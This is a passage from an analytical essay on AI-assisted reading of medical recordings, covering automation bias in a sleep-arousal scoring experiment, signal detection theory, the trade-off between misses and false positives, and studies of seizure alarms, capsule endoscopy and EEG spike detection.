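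False positives rose under this standard too, from 397 to 532, while misses fell from 819 to 580. But 64 percent of the added marks were correct by this standard, a higher share than among the marks the scorers had made alone, so precision rose along with recall. The difference between the standards was especially large for HU-1, with two of the 31 added marks correct by the consensus and 22 by the laboratory's standard.

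As a hypothetical example, suppose the laboratory's expert and one of the eight scorers marked a slight EEG change as an arousal, while the other seven scorers left it unmarked. The consensus is that no arousal occurred. The AI, trained on thousands of the laboratory's marks, suggests an arousal. If one of the seven accepts the suggestion, the change counts as a new false positive against the consensus but as a corrected miss against the laboratory's standard.

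At least 57 of the AI's 210 suggestions were correct only by the laboratory's standard, since 130 were correct by that standard and 73 by the consensus. Accepting such suggestions moved the scorers toward the laboratory's more generous standard for an arousal. Working alone, they averaged 107 marks over the two recordings. After the second pass they averaged 154, close to the laboratory's 160 and about twice the consensus total of 76. Their arousal index rose from roughly 18 per hour to 26, compared with 27 from the laboratory's marks and 13 from the consensus. A clinician would get a different impression of the patient's sleep depending on whether the scorer had seen the suggestions.

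Both standards are biased. The laboratory's standard favors the AI that was trained on it, and anyone who follows that AI. Kraft and colleagues consider the consensus more balanced and better suited to claims about correctness, but it is biased against AI-assisted scoring, because each scorer's unaided marks helped build it and the marks they added with the AI did not. The consensus also can't contain an arousal that all nine annotators overlooked, or that only one of them marked, so if a scorer found such an arousal with the AI's help, it would be counted as a false positive. The unchanged F1 may therefore hide a modest improvement. Measuring any such improvement would require a panel of experts who took no part in the experiment, which Kraft and colleagues recommend for future studies.

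Summaries of the experiment can easily omit that the result depends on the standard used. The doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, *Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Kraft, 2026), reports "significant improvements in human-AI collaboration compared to unaided human performance". That is true of the event scores under the laboratory's standard, but there was no measurable improvement under the consensus.

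The best candidates for automation bias are the added marks that were wrong by both standards. Of the 374 added marks, 135 were wrong by the laboratory's standard. Some of these may have matched one of the ten consensus arousals that the laboratory had not marked. Even if each scorer made as many such matches as their counts permit, about 82 marks were wrong by both standards, again assuming that deletions can be ignored. So between 22 and 36 percent of the additions had no support from either standard.

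The scorers probably had the evidence to reject some of the AI's suggestions. Several said that the AI had marked arousals while the patient was awake, or too close together with too little sleep in between, both of which the scoring rules exclude. Scorers could also check doubtful suggestions against the EEG, where an arousal must be visible to count. According to Kraft and colleagues' analysis of its predictions, the AI relied most on breathing movements and pulse, and less on the EEG. But the published counts don't separate suggestions that broke the rules from those that were merely debatable, so the number of true commission errors is unknown.

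### Scorer HU-5

One of the eight scorers, HU-5, relied on the AI far more than the others. Even without it, HU-5 marked 212 arousals where the consensus had 76. In the second pass HU-5 added another 99. This cut misses from 20 to one, the fewest of any scorer, but raised false positives from 156 to 236, the most. F1 stayed at 0.39, the lowest of the eight. HU-5 made at least 38 of the roughly 82 added marks that were wrong by both standards.

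In the final questionnaire, the scorers read that the low threshold caused more false suggestions and were asked what they thought of this approach. HU-5 answered that 95 percent were correctly marked, and also told the moderator that no other sleep system could match this one. For the two second-pass patients, 35 percent of the suggestions were correct by the consensus and 62 percent by the laboratory's standard. Kraft and colleagues see the remark as a sign of misplaced trust. HU-5 could also have meant that the AI found 95 percent of the arousals, which is close to the 73 of 76 it found by the consensus. If so, HU-5's mistake was to assume that the AI's suggestions were usually correct because it missed few arousals. HU-5 also had a loose standard for an arousal, which probably made the false suggestions look convincing.

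HU-5's last session used AI-first assistance without explanations, on a patient nobody in the experiment had scored alone. HU-5 went from one suggestion to the next, accepted nearly all of them and never looked at the stretches in between. No other scorer tried this highlighted-only review. The session took five minutes, against a group median of 18, and HU-5 ended with the most accurate arousal count of all eight scorers.

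This result has a simpler explanation than a benefit from over-reliance. HU-5 usually made too many marks but made none in the unflagged stretches because HU-5 skipped them, so the final count was almost the same as the AI's. The AI's count happened to be good for this patient, with 263 suggestions over the whole night compared with the laboratory's 233 arousals. The other scorers used their own judgment about what to accept and add, and most marked far too few arousals by the laboratory's standard, typically around 43 percent below its count.

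The AI's total was close only because most of its errors cancelled out. Over that whole night, it made 71 wrong suggestions and missed 41 arousals. Kraft and colleagues give no separate error counts for the part of the night that HU-5 reviewed. This patient also has no expert consensus, and "most accurate" means closest to the laboratory whose marks were used to train the AI.

HU-5 also couldn't have known that the method would work well on this recording. On another of the 14 test recordings, the AI made 487 suggestions where the laboratory had marked 182 arousals. Accepting them all would have made the arousal index more than two and a half times too high, and a scorer who marked arousals as readily as HU-5 would have had little reason to suspect this after spending five minutes on the suggestions alone.

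None of the eight scorers had used this system before, and the whole study lasted about five and a half hours per person, including breaks. HU-5 started skipping the unflagged stretches within that time. With months of routine use, more scorers might start doing the same, especially under a heavy workload, or they might learn the AI's typical mistakes and reject more of them. The experiment was too short to show which is more likely. It also had too few scorers to show how common HU-5's behavior is, since one in eight is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about half.

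## When fewer misses are worth more false positives

With the AI's suggestions, the eight scorers in the sleep-arousal experiment had 101 fewer misses and 273 more false positives. Suggestions can reduce misses by helping scorers tell arousals from similar-looking activity, which should also reduce false positives. They can also simply lead scorers to mark more events, some correctly and some wrongly. Marking more may still be worthwhile, but only if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false positive.

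### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each candidate gives the observer some evidence, that real events give more on average, and that the evidence from events and non-events overlaps. The observer marks everything above a cutoff, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from events and from non-events, in standard deviations. (Medical papers also use "sensitivity" to mean recall, a different quantity.) The criterion's position, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages, and it is negative for someone who marks freely.

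d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of events the observer marks, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events the observer marks. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.98 becomes about 2.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people who try to pick out faces they have seen before. The first recognizes 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16 percent of the new ones. The second recognizes 98 percent but wrongly accepts 50 percent. Both distinguish old faces from new equally well, with a d′ of 2, and differ only in their criterion, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second. The second person's memory seems worse because their average accuracy is 74 percent, compared with 84 percent for the first.

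We can't calculate d′ for a whole night of sleep, because it requires a list of non-events. We can estimate it for the AI's suggestions, because the wrong ones serve as non-events. Scorers accepted an estimated 50 to 57 percent of correct suggestions and 25 to 37 percent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. This is low, but these were hard cases, since the scorers had already marked the more obvious arousals on their own.

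People also adjust their criterion to how common the events are. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Searchers give up sooner when targets are rare, and they require more evidence before reporting one. A reader looking for rare seizures may do the same. An event is much more likely in a stretch the AI flags than elsewhere, so the reader has good reason to accept weaker evidence there.

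### One criterion for suggestions and another for silence

Robinson and Sorkin formalized this idea in 1985 as the contingent criterion model. As Bartlett and McCarley (2017) explain in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, the aid judges first, and the person then uses a lower criterion if the aid has flagged something and a higher one if it has not. When misses and false positives cost the same, the best cutoff is:

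β = (1 − p) / p

Here p is the probability of a real event given the aid's response. The person should mark an event if their own evidence is at least β times as likely when an event is present as when it is absent. If a miss is k times as bad as a false positive, β falls by a factor of k.

In the sleep experiment, 35 percent of the AI's suggestions were correct by the experts' consensus. That makes β about 1.9, so the scorer should accept a suggestion only if their own evidence favors an arousal by nearly two to one. The criterion should be far stricter where the AI suggested nothing. If each suggestion and each missed arousal had its own 30-second page, the AI left 510 of the 720 pages blank and only three of those contained an arousal, which makes β about 170. These figures assume that the scorer and the AI make their errors independently. If the same artifact can cause both to make an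 error, their agreement is weaker evidence of an arousal.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the two criteria. A reader with a d′ of 2 judges 100 real events and 100 false candidates. An aid flags 80 of the real events and 20 of the false candidates.

| | Events marked | False positives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Reader alone | 84 | 16 | 32 |
| Reader with a lower criterion for flagged candidates only | 93 | 20 | 27 |
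| Reader who also uses a higher criterion for unflagged ones | 89 | 11 | 22 |

The reader's own ability does not change, but the aid adds information, so the two together perform better than either alone. Misses and false positives both fall only if the reader becomes more lenient where the aid marks an event and stricter where it does not. A reader who only becomes more lenient has fewer misses but more false positives, much like the sleep scorers, who added many marks and deleted almost none.

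People seem to shift their criterion too little. Bartlett and McCarley had students judge whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or orange, with and without an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. The best criteria would have been −1.19 and 1.19, depending on the aid's answer, but the students' averaged −0.54 and 0.60. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54, and ideal use of it would have added another 0.69. On average, they would have done better by leaving every decision to whichever was more accurate, themselves or the aid.

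Someone could give an aid too little weight overall and still show automation bias by accepting some suggestions that are plainly wrong. A model in which people sometimes defer to the aid, whatever they see, fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data almost equally well. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports two later experiments in which a mixture of criterion shifts and this kind of deference fitted best. These experiments used quick judgments about single images or sets of numbers, though, and reading an EEG may be different.

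An aid can also shift the criterion without improving accuracy. In the experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants used an aid that was 85 percent reliable and made mostly false-alarm errors. They became more willing to report a target but were less accurate than without the aid.

### The break-even rules

How accurate do added marks have to be to improve a reader's score? Let M be the number of marks and N the number of events in the reference standard. F1 can then be written as:

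F1 = 2TP / (M + N)

Suppose the reader adds m marks and a share q of them are correct. The numerator grows by 2qm and the denominator by m. A fraction rises if the ratio of what is added to its top and bottom, here 2q, is larger than the fraction itself. F1 therefore rises only if:

q > F1 / 2

F2 equals 5TP / (M + 4N), so by the same reasoning it rises only if:

q > F2 / 5

The third rule uses costs directly. The added marks remove qm misses, each of which would have cost k, and create (1 − q)m false positives, each of which costs 1. The exchange pays only if kq is greater than 1 − q, or:

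q > 1 / (1 + k)

In the sleep experiment q was 0.27, and pooling all eight scorers' counts gives:

| Measure | Alone → with AI | Precision the added marks needed | Their actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.555 → 0.552 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| F2 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

F1 stayed flat because the precision of the added marks happened to be almost exactly at F1's break-even point. F2 rose because its break-even point is much lower. Accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer misses was worthwhile only if one miss was worse than about 2.7 false positives.

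F1 implies an exchange rate between misses and false positives. Combining the first and third rules gives k = 2/F1 − 1, where k is the number of added false positives that offset one avoided miss. At an F1 of 0.555, k is 2.6, and the two errors count equally only when F1 is 1. The same calculation for F2 gives a rate of about 7. An unchanged F1 therefore doesn't mean that the scorers' changes in misses and false positives balanced out for patients.

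The rules also explain why the same AI can raise a weak scorer's F1 and lower a strong one's. HU-6 had an F1 of 0.48 alone, so added marks would raise it if their precision was above 0.24, and 26 of the 67 marks HU-6 added were correct (0.39). HU-1 had an F1 of 0.70 alone, so the threshold was 0.35, but only two of the 31 added marks were correct. The added marks were worthwhile if a miss was more than 1.6 times as bad as a false positive for HU-6, and more than 14.5 times as bad for HU-1.

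The reference standard matters just as much. Judged against the hospital laboratory's marks, 64 percent of the additions were correct, so the exchange was worthwhile even if a miss was only 0.6 times as bad as a false positive. A sleep laboratory has to decide what counts as a miss before it asks whether a miss is worth 2.7 false positives.

### What a miss costs

The value of k depends on what happens after someone marks an event. In newborns, a falsely marked seizure can lead to treatment with a drug the baby doesn't need. Spagnoli and Pisani (2024), in *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, report that phenobarbital, the usual first choice, works in about half of cases and can cause low blood pressure, sedation and weakened breathing. Experimental data also suggest that it may harm developing neurons. But prolonged or repeated seizures may worsen a brain injury, and babies treated within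 an hour of onset had fewer seizures over the next day.

These considerations probably make k greater than 1 for a long seizure, but nobody can give a reliable figure. Spagnoli and Pisani cite a Cochrane review of babies with brain injury from lack of oxygen. It found, on weak evidence, that treating seizures visible only on the EEG in addition to those with outward signs may make little or no difference to deaths in hospital or later epilepsy. The harm from a miss must also vary within one recording, because missing a baby's only seizure may leave the baby untreated, while missing the tenth may change nothing.

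No fixed k makes sense for the arousal index, because misses and false positives cancel each other out in the count. The sleep scorers working alone already marked more arousals on average than the consensus contained, so further additions, even correct ones, moved the average index further from the consensus value. The laboratory's count was much higher, so even wrong additions moved the average index closer to it.

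An error near a diagnostic boundary can change the diagnosis. Suppose a patient has 87 breathing events in six hours, an apnea-hypopnea index of 14.5. If three false arousals each turn a slight drop in airflow into a countable hypopnea, the index reaches 15 and the diagnosis changes from mild to moderate sleep apnea. The same three errors would not change the diagnosis for a patient with an index of 40. In capsule endoscopy, a video search of the bowel, the diagnosis could depend on a single missed lesion, so k may be very high.

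Developers also need to distinguish a false suggestion from a false positive. A false suggestion that the clinician rejects takes only a little time, which is why Kraft and colleagues tolerated so many. But the scorers accepted roughly one in three or four of the new ones, and those became false positives. Raising the decision threshold from 0.11 to 0.29 would have increased the detector's own F1 against the consensus from 0.51 to 0.59. It is unknown whether the scorers would also have done better with the higher threshold.

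### Seizure alarms for newborns

The best evidence on trading more false positives for fewer misses in clinical care comes from a randomized trial. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) tested an algorithm called ANSeR in eight neonatal units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. All the babies had or were at risk of seizures and had continuous EEG monitoring. For half of them, a bedside laptop also displayed the probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when the probability passed 0.5.

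For each hour, staff recorded on a form whether they had recognized a seizure. Two experts who didn't know which babies had the algorithm later annotated the recordings, and a seizure counted if their marks overlapped by at least 30 seconds. The analysis included 128 babies with the algorithm and 130 without it. Brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Without ANSeR | With ANSeR | Difference in points |
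|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: babies with seizures whom staff identified | 89.5% (78.4 to 97.5) | 81.3% (66.7 to 93.3) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Specificity: babies without seizures whom staff cleared | 89.1% (82.5 to 94.7) | 84.4% (76.9 to 91.0) | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
| False detection rate: share of identified babies who had no seizures | 22.7% (11.6 to 35.9) | 36.6% (22.7 to 52.1) | 13.9 (−5.2 to 32.7) |
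| Seizure hours recognized | 45.3% (34.5 to 58.3) | 66.0% (53.8 to 77.3) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Share of hours marked on the form that had no seizure | 37.4% | 39.3% | 1.9 (−14.0 to 18.6) |

Only the difference in recognized seizure hours was statistically significant. The algorithm helped staff recognize more of the hours in which seizures occurred, with little change in the share of false identifications. It did not help them identify which babies had seizures, and all three measures for babies were slightly worse with it.

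We can estimate d′ here because hours, unlike arousals, can be counted whether or not anything happened in them. Staff with the algorithm wrongly marked 97 of about 6,480 seizure-free hours (1.5 percent), compared with 80 of about 6,690 (1.2 percent) without it. With the algorithm, d′ rises from about 2.1 to about 2.6, and c falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Staff seem to have become better at telling seizure hours from seizure-free ones and a little more willing to mark an hour.

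The algorithm also compares well under the break-even rule. If staff with the algorithm had performed at the other group's rates, they would have recognized about 56 fewer seizure hours and made about 20 fewer false detections. About 74 percent of the extra detections were correct, so the exchange can be worthwhile even if a miss does less than half as much harm as a false positive. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the seizure hours came from only 70 babies. An hour also counted as recognized if staff gave a drug in that hour or the next, while false detections came only from the forms.

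The high alarm threshold may be one reason for the better trade-off. In earlier tests, a threshold of 0.5 detected 53 percent of seizures with one false alarm about every 25 hours, while 0.3 detected 75 percent with one about every three hours. Pavel and colleagues chose 0.5 because they feared that staff would lose confidence in frequent alarms or silence them. The task was also different. Sleep scorers look at every page, but nobody in a busy neonatal unit watches the EEG all the time, so an alarm can help just by getting someone to look.

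The results by day of the week fit this explanation. At weekends, staff recognized 73 percent of seizure hours with the algorithm and 37 percent without it, compared with 64 and 47 percent on weekdays. But Pavel and colleagues made this comparison only after the trial. Alarms may also have reminded staff to fill in the form, in which case part of the overall gain was better record-keeping.

The trial's data are compatible with a substantial increase in inappropriate drug use, although Pavel and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did not lead to unnecessary medication. Among babies without seizures, 10 of 96 (10.4 percent) received at least one inappropriate antiseizure drug with the algorithm, compared with 4 of 92 (4.3 percent) without it. The difference was 6.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.3 to 13.5.

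### Wearable EEG, with and without marks

Readers can also reject almost all of the suggestions. In *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring*, Frankel, Lehmkuhle and colleagues (2021) tested a system of four small sensors worn on the scalp. Three epileptologists read recordings from 20 patients, ten of whom had 24 seizures between them. They read each recording once with an algorithm's marks and once without, in random order, and did not know that the recordings were repeated. A seizure counted as found if at least two of the three marked it.

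With the marks, average recall per patient rose from 61 to 68 percent and average precision fell from 80 to 73 percent. This looks like a smaller version of the trade-off in the sleep experiment, but the change in recall wasn't statistically significant, and the total number of seizures found fell from 11 of 24 to 9. Average recall can rise while the total falls because the average gives each patient equal weight. With ten patients, finding one patient's only seizure raises the average by ten points, while missing one of another patient's six seizures lowers it by less than two.

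The readers also responded differently to the marks. One reader found fewer seizures and made fewer false detections per hour with the marks, which is consistent with a stricter criterion. Agreement among the three readers on the known seizures fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.49.

The algorithm had found 21 of the 24 seizures, so the readers could have gained much more from it. Three patients' recordings contained 131 false marks, 99 of them in a single recording. One reader accepted one of these marks, and the others accepted none. In the recording with 99 false marks, however, the consensus also included none of the six correct marks, one of which was for a seizure it had included without the algorithm. The consensus also omitted two convulsive seizures that the algorithm had marked, though it had included both when the recordings were unmarked.

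Frankel and colleagues suggest that so many false marks may have led the readers to distrust all the marks. That is plausible, but experts who read the same EEG twice will mark it somewhat differently anyway, and with 24 seizures a change of two could easily be chance. The readers said they had read each recording in full before comparing their findings with the algorithm's marks. This probably protected them from commission errors, but they then gave the algorithm too little weight to benefit from its high recall.

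### When both errors fall

A study of surgical images found something closer to a pure gain in sensitivity. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people, from medical students to expert surgeons, to outline the sella, the bony area through which surgeons reach the pituitary gland, on six still images. Participants first drew the outline alone, then saw the AI's outline over their own and could revise theirs.

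Errors here are measured as areas rather than events. The area wrongly included fell from 24.6 to 19.8 percent, and the area wrongly left out fell from 20.7 to 17.0 percent, both as percentages of the combined area of the participant's outline and the reference. The Dice score, which is F1 calculated on areas, rose from 0.71 to 0.78. Larger outlines alone would not explain both decreases, because they would have left out less of the sella but included more of what surrounds it.

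Students gained the most, from 0.66 to 0.79, while experts went from 0.73 to 0.75. With the AI, students scored higher than experts, which suggests that many students largely adopted its outline. This usually helped, but their outlines got worse on 22 percent of the images.

The task also made it easier to reduce both kinds of error. Every image contained a sella, and Khan and colleagues chose clear frames, so participants only had to decide where the sella's edges were. Moving an outline sideways removes a wrong area and adds a correct one at once, whereas a sleep scorer has to add a missed arousal and delete a false one separately.

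## Checking only what the AI highlights

A reader who checks only the AI's suggestions can reject the wrong ones but can't recover an event that the AI missed. One of the eight sleep scorers chose to work this way for one patient. This is an established method in capsule endoscopy and some EEG work, and manufacturers sell software designed for it. The number of events missed this way depends on the AI's recall, which the reader can't observe.

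### The AI's recall is a ceiling

Suppose a recording contains N events, and the AI has recall R and precision P. The AI makes RN correct suggestions and RN(1 − P)/P wrong ones. The reader accepts a share a of the correct suggestions and a share b of the wrong ones, and marks nothing else. The result is:

Recall = aR

Precision = aP / (aP + b(1 − P))

A reader who checks only the AI's suggestions can't have a higher recall than the AI, because they don't look for events it missed. They can still reach a precision of 1 by rejecting every wrong suggestion, however low the AI's precision is. If an AI has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.50, and a reader accepts 90 percent of its correct suggestions and 20 percent of its wrong ones, precision rises to 0.82. Recall falls to 0.72 because the reader also rejects some real events.

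A reader who searches the rest of the recording as well, and finds a share u of the events the AI missed, has:

Recall = aR + u(1 − R)

If u is 0.6 in the same example, recall is 0.84 instead of 0.72. The search improves recall only slightly when R is close to 1 and much more when R is lower, but it takes about as long either way. The reader can also add false positives while searching.

Reviewers who check only the AI's highlights can still find more events than they would unaided. This happens when aR is greater than h, where a is the share of correct suggestions the reviewer accepts, R is the detector's recall, and h is the share of events the reviewer would find alone. The eight sleep scorers working alone found 67 percent of the consensus arousals on average. A scorer with that average who accepts 90 percent of correct suggestions would find more arousals by checking only the suggestions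 if the detector's recall were above about 0.74.

### Three nights with the same detector

Kraft and colleagues tested their arousal detector on 14 whole nights. It missed 451 of the 2,720 arousals the laboratory had marked, or 17 percent. The share missed on a single night ranged from 3 to 38 percent. The table shows the nights with the lowest and highest shares and one in between, with the laboratory's marks as the reference standard.

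| Recording | Laboratory's arousals | Correct suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Missed arousals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 233 | 192 | 71 | 41 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 76 | 74 | 128 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 94 | 58 | 35 | 36 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A reader who accepts everything gets exactly these errors. The next table shows how the total number of marks, and therefore the arousal index, would differ from the laboratory's under three ways of working.

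| What the reader does | Recording 3 | Recording 8 | Recording 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every suggestion | 263 (+13%) | 202 (+166%) | 93 (−1%) |
| Accepts only the correct ones | 192 (−18%) | 74 (−3%) | 58 (−38%) |
| Also finds half of the missed arousals | 212 (−9%) | 75 (−1%) | 76 (−19%) |

Careful checking of the AI's suggestions is essential on recording 8, where searching the remaining pages would gain almost nothing. On recording 14, the same checking makes the arousal index much less accurate. Accepting every suggestion gives nearly the right count because the 35 wrong suggestions offset 36 missed arousals, so a reader who removes the wrong ones gets an index 38 percent too low.

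A reviewer who judged every suggestion correctly still wouldn't know how many arousals the detector had missed. In both recording 1 and recording 11, 77 percent of the detector's suggestions were right, but it missed 5 percent of the arousals in recording 1 and 34 percent in recording 11.

Many wrong suggestions may be a sign that the detector missed few arousals. On five of the 14 nights, more than half of the suggestions were wrong, and on four of those five the detector missed no more than about 6 percent of the arousals. A fixed decision threshold is probably too low for some patients and too high for others. When it is too high, the reader sees a short list with few wrong suggestions and has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

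### Selected frames in capsule endoscopy

In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that takes around 50,000 pictures over about eight hours. Doctors mostly use it to look for the source of unexplained bleeding in the small bowel, and that source may be visible in only a few pictures. Several manufacturers offer software that picks out the pictures most likely to matter.

Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, reviewed eight comparisons of AI-assisted and ordinary reading. One was a 2024 trial by Spada and colleagues at 14 European centers, which analyzed 133 patients. Doctors read each patient's whole video, and in a blinded second reading saw only the frames the AI had selected. Average reading time fell from 33.7 to 3.8 minutes. The share of patients in whom doctors found a lesion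 that might explain the bleeding (the diagnostic yield) rose by 11.3 percentage points. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, give the yield as 62.4 percent for the whole videos and 73.7 percent for the AI-selected frames.

A lesion missed by both readings lowers both yields equally, so the 11.3-point difference between them doesn't depend on how the trial handled such lesions, but the miss rates might. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard reading in Spada's trial missed 35.2 percent of lesions and the AI-assisted reading missed 12.1 percent. If the total included only lesions that at least one reading had found, both rates are too low.

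Studies of older software show how much depends on what the AI leaves out. TOP100 reduces the video to 100 pictures, about 0.2 percent of the usual total. In a study of 111 patients with visible bleeding, it cut the median reading time from 23 to 1.9 minutes and showed 88 percent of the high-risk lesions that ordinary reading had found. In another study in Al-Juhani and colleagues' review, TOP100 did better than ordinary reading for active bleeding and abnormal blood vessels but worse for ulcers. An early version of ExpressView, a program for a different capsule, halved the reading time but lowered sensitivity by 11 percentage points.

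Mushtaq and colleagues tested a more cautious selection on 242 patients in the UK. Their software reduced the average number of images from 96,700 to 15,364, and average reading time fell from 38.1 to 18.3 minutes. Two experts who knew the patients' histories also read every case, and their findings were the reference standard. A lesion that both ordinary and AI-assisted reading missed could therefore still be counted if the experts saw it.

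Standard reading missed 19 of the 128 patients in whom the experts found a diagnosis, and AI-assisted reading missed six. The paper's abstract reports better specificity with the AI and a sensitivity of 96.5 percent for standard reading. But 19 misses among 128 patients mean a sensitivity of 85 percent, so the AI's advantage was in finding lesions. Some of that advantage may be due to memory, because the doctors had read the same videos in standard mode weeks or months earlier.

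Miyazono and colleagues showed two experienced endoscopists the full video of 249 examinations. The endoscopists divided the examinations so that one read each video with the AI's boxes drawn around possible lesions and the other read it without them. They found 98.8 percent of 1,550 lesions with the boxes and 86.4 percent without them, and average reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes with the boxes. A third endoscopist settled disagreements but did not search for lesions that both had missed, so the total excludes those lesions.

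The AI drew an average of 1,470 boxes per video, and 63 percent of them marked no confirmed lesion. The readers rejected nearly all of the wrong boxes, which the sleep scorers could not do with their wrong suggestions. But when the readers used the AI, they recorded only lesions it had boxed, even though they looked through the entire video.

One explanation is that the AI had already flagged almost every visible lesion. Another is that the boxes drew attention away from the rest of the picture, which would fit eye-tracking evidence that visual cues narrow a reader's search. The endoscopists reading without boxes recorded 18 lesions that their AI-assisted colleague had missed. If the AI had failed to flag some of these, there were lesions left to find, and the AI-assisted endoscopist missed them despite looking at the whole video.

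The full review is also why this method saved only about four minutes. In the studies Al-Juhani and colleagues surveyed, the software saved between 20 and 58 minutes, largely because doctors looked at far fewer pictures. None of those studies measured whether patients got treatment sooner or bled less afterwards.

### Detected spikes in EEG

Hospitals already widely use automatic detection of spikes and seizures, according to *Seminar in Epileptology* (2025). Spikes, or interictal epileptiform discharges, are brief abnormal waves that occur between seizures and help diagnose epilepsy. In *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges*, Kural, Jing and colleagues (2022) tested a form of highlighted-only review on 20-minute recordings. Three raters applied a fixed definition of a discharge to the software's detections. Kural and colleagues found that this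 method was about as accurate overall as conventional reading at identifying recordings with discharges, had high specificity, and took significantly less time.

According to the formulas, specificity should be high because human checking removes false detections. In an earlier test by Fürbass, Kural and colleagues (2020), reported in *An artificial intelligence based EEG algorithm*, software working alone identified 89 percent of the recordings with discharges from patients with epilepsy, at a specificity of 70 percent. An expert who checked only the software's detections could have raised its specificity but not its sensitivity.

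How much recall this kind of sorting needs depends on the number of discharges. If a recording contains k discharges and the AI finds each with probability R, independently of the others, then:

Probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − R)^k

An AI with a recall of 0.62 would find at least one of five discharges 99 percent of the time, but that figure would drop to 62 percent if the recording contained only one. It would also be lower than 99 percent if all five discharges looked alike and the AI was bad at recognizing that shape. Ma and colleagues use the term "accuracy paradox" for the gap between good results on whole recordings or pre-cut segments and the precision needed to interpret single events.

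Sometimes a reviewer needs only a sample of the events. In *Feasibility of high‐density electric source imaging in the presurgical workflow*, Heide, van de Velden and colleagues (2023) studied 22 patients who later had successful epilepsy surgery. A clinician first marked discharges by reading the complete recordings, most of which lasted around 15 hours. At least six months later, the same clinician checked only the two-second stretches that a commercial detector had flagged. Average review time fell from 305 to 30 minutes, even though the clinician had to reject about 96 percent of the detections as false.

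The detector found 77 percent of the discharges the clinician marked in the full reading. But the clinician marked more discharges when checking only the detections, an average of 116 per patient compared with 74, though the difference was not statistically significant. On those averages, only about 57 of the 116 could have been among the original 74. Many of the rest may be discharges the clinician overlooked during five hours of reading, but they could also be false positives, since no second expert checked them.

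Heide and colleagues used the discharges to estimate where in the brain they came from. About 30 to 40 similar discharges were enough for a stable estimate, and the two methods of review gave locations that did not differ significantly. Missing a discharge therefore mattered little if the detector had found enough similar ones. However, the study excluded patients whose seizures started in more than one place. In such a patient, a detector that found discharges from only one source could provide enough for a stable estimate, but the estimate would leave out the other source.

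### Compared with a tired reader

The case for checking only what the AI highlights depends on comparing it with how people actually read, which may be hurried. Mushtaq and colleagues cite evidence that doctors' accuracy can fall sharply after just one capsule video, and that they miss about 11 percent of lesions and 19 percent of masses. *Rewiring the brain* (2026) notes that continuous EEG monitoring produces more data than staff can review by hand. If nobody has time to read a whole recording, checking the AI's suggestions is better than checking nothing.

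Miyazono and colleagues' results also support checking only what the AI highlights, although their readers saw whole videos. Every lesion those readers recorded had a box, so they would have lost none of them if they had looked only at pictures with boxes and judged them the same way. They would still have found more than the 86.4 percent of lesions that unaided readers found.

The argument against checking only what the AI highlights is that the AI tends to miss the same kinds of event every time. The lesions missed in Miyazono and colleagues' AI-assisted readings were often behind bubbles or debris, near the edge of the picture or partly out of view. A tired doctor's misses are probably more scattered, so a colleague or a repeat examination has a fair chance of catching them. If every hospital uses the same software, a doctor who gives a second opinion based on the frames it selects will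 usually miss the same lesions as the first doctor.

Researchers who report good results still tend to advise against skipping unflagged material. Miyazono and colleagues write that clinicians must still review it because the AI sometimes misses lesions, and Mushtaq and colleagues want doctors to remain able to review every case by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) recommends using automated EEG reading as a second reader, a triage tool or a measurement aid. This caution seems right for an arousal index and for a patient who may have only one lesion, but it seems less convincing for a recording with hundreds of similar spikes.

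### Misses that never enter the count

Verification bias arises when people check a test's positive results but not its negative ones. This happens when reviewers check only what the AI highlights, so the events it misses go undetected.

On recording 14, a perfectly accurate reader who checked only the AI's suggestions would confirm 58 arousals and reject 35 suggestions. The finished file would contain only arousals that the AI had suggested, so the AI's recall would appear to be 100 percent, although it was actually 62 percent. Its recall on recording 8 would also appear to be 100 percent, but was actually 97 percent.

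The files do correctly show that the reader rejected 38 percent of suggestions on recording 14 and 63 percent on recording 8. A laboratory that judged the detector by these files would think the detector had done better on recording 14, where it missed over a third of the arousals. The laboratory might then raise the decision threshold to reduce rejections on nights like recording 8, which would make its files look better but cause the detector to miss more arousals.

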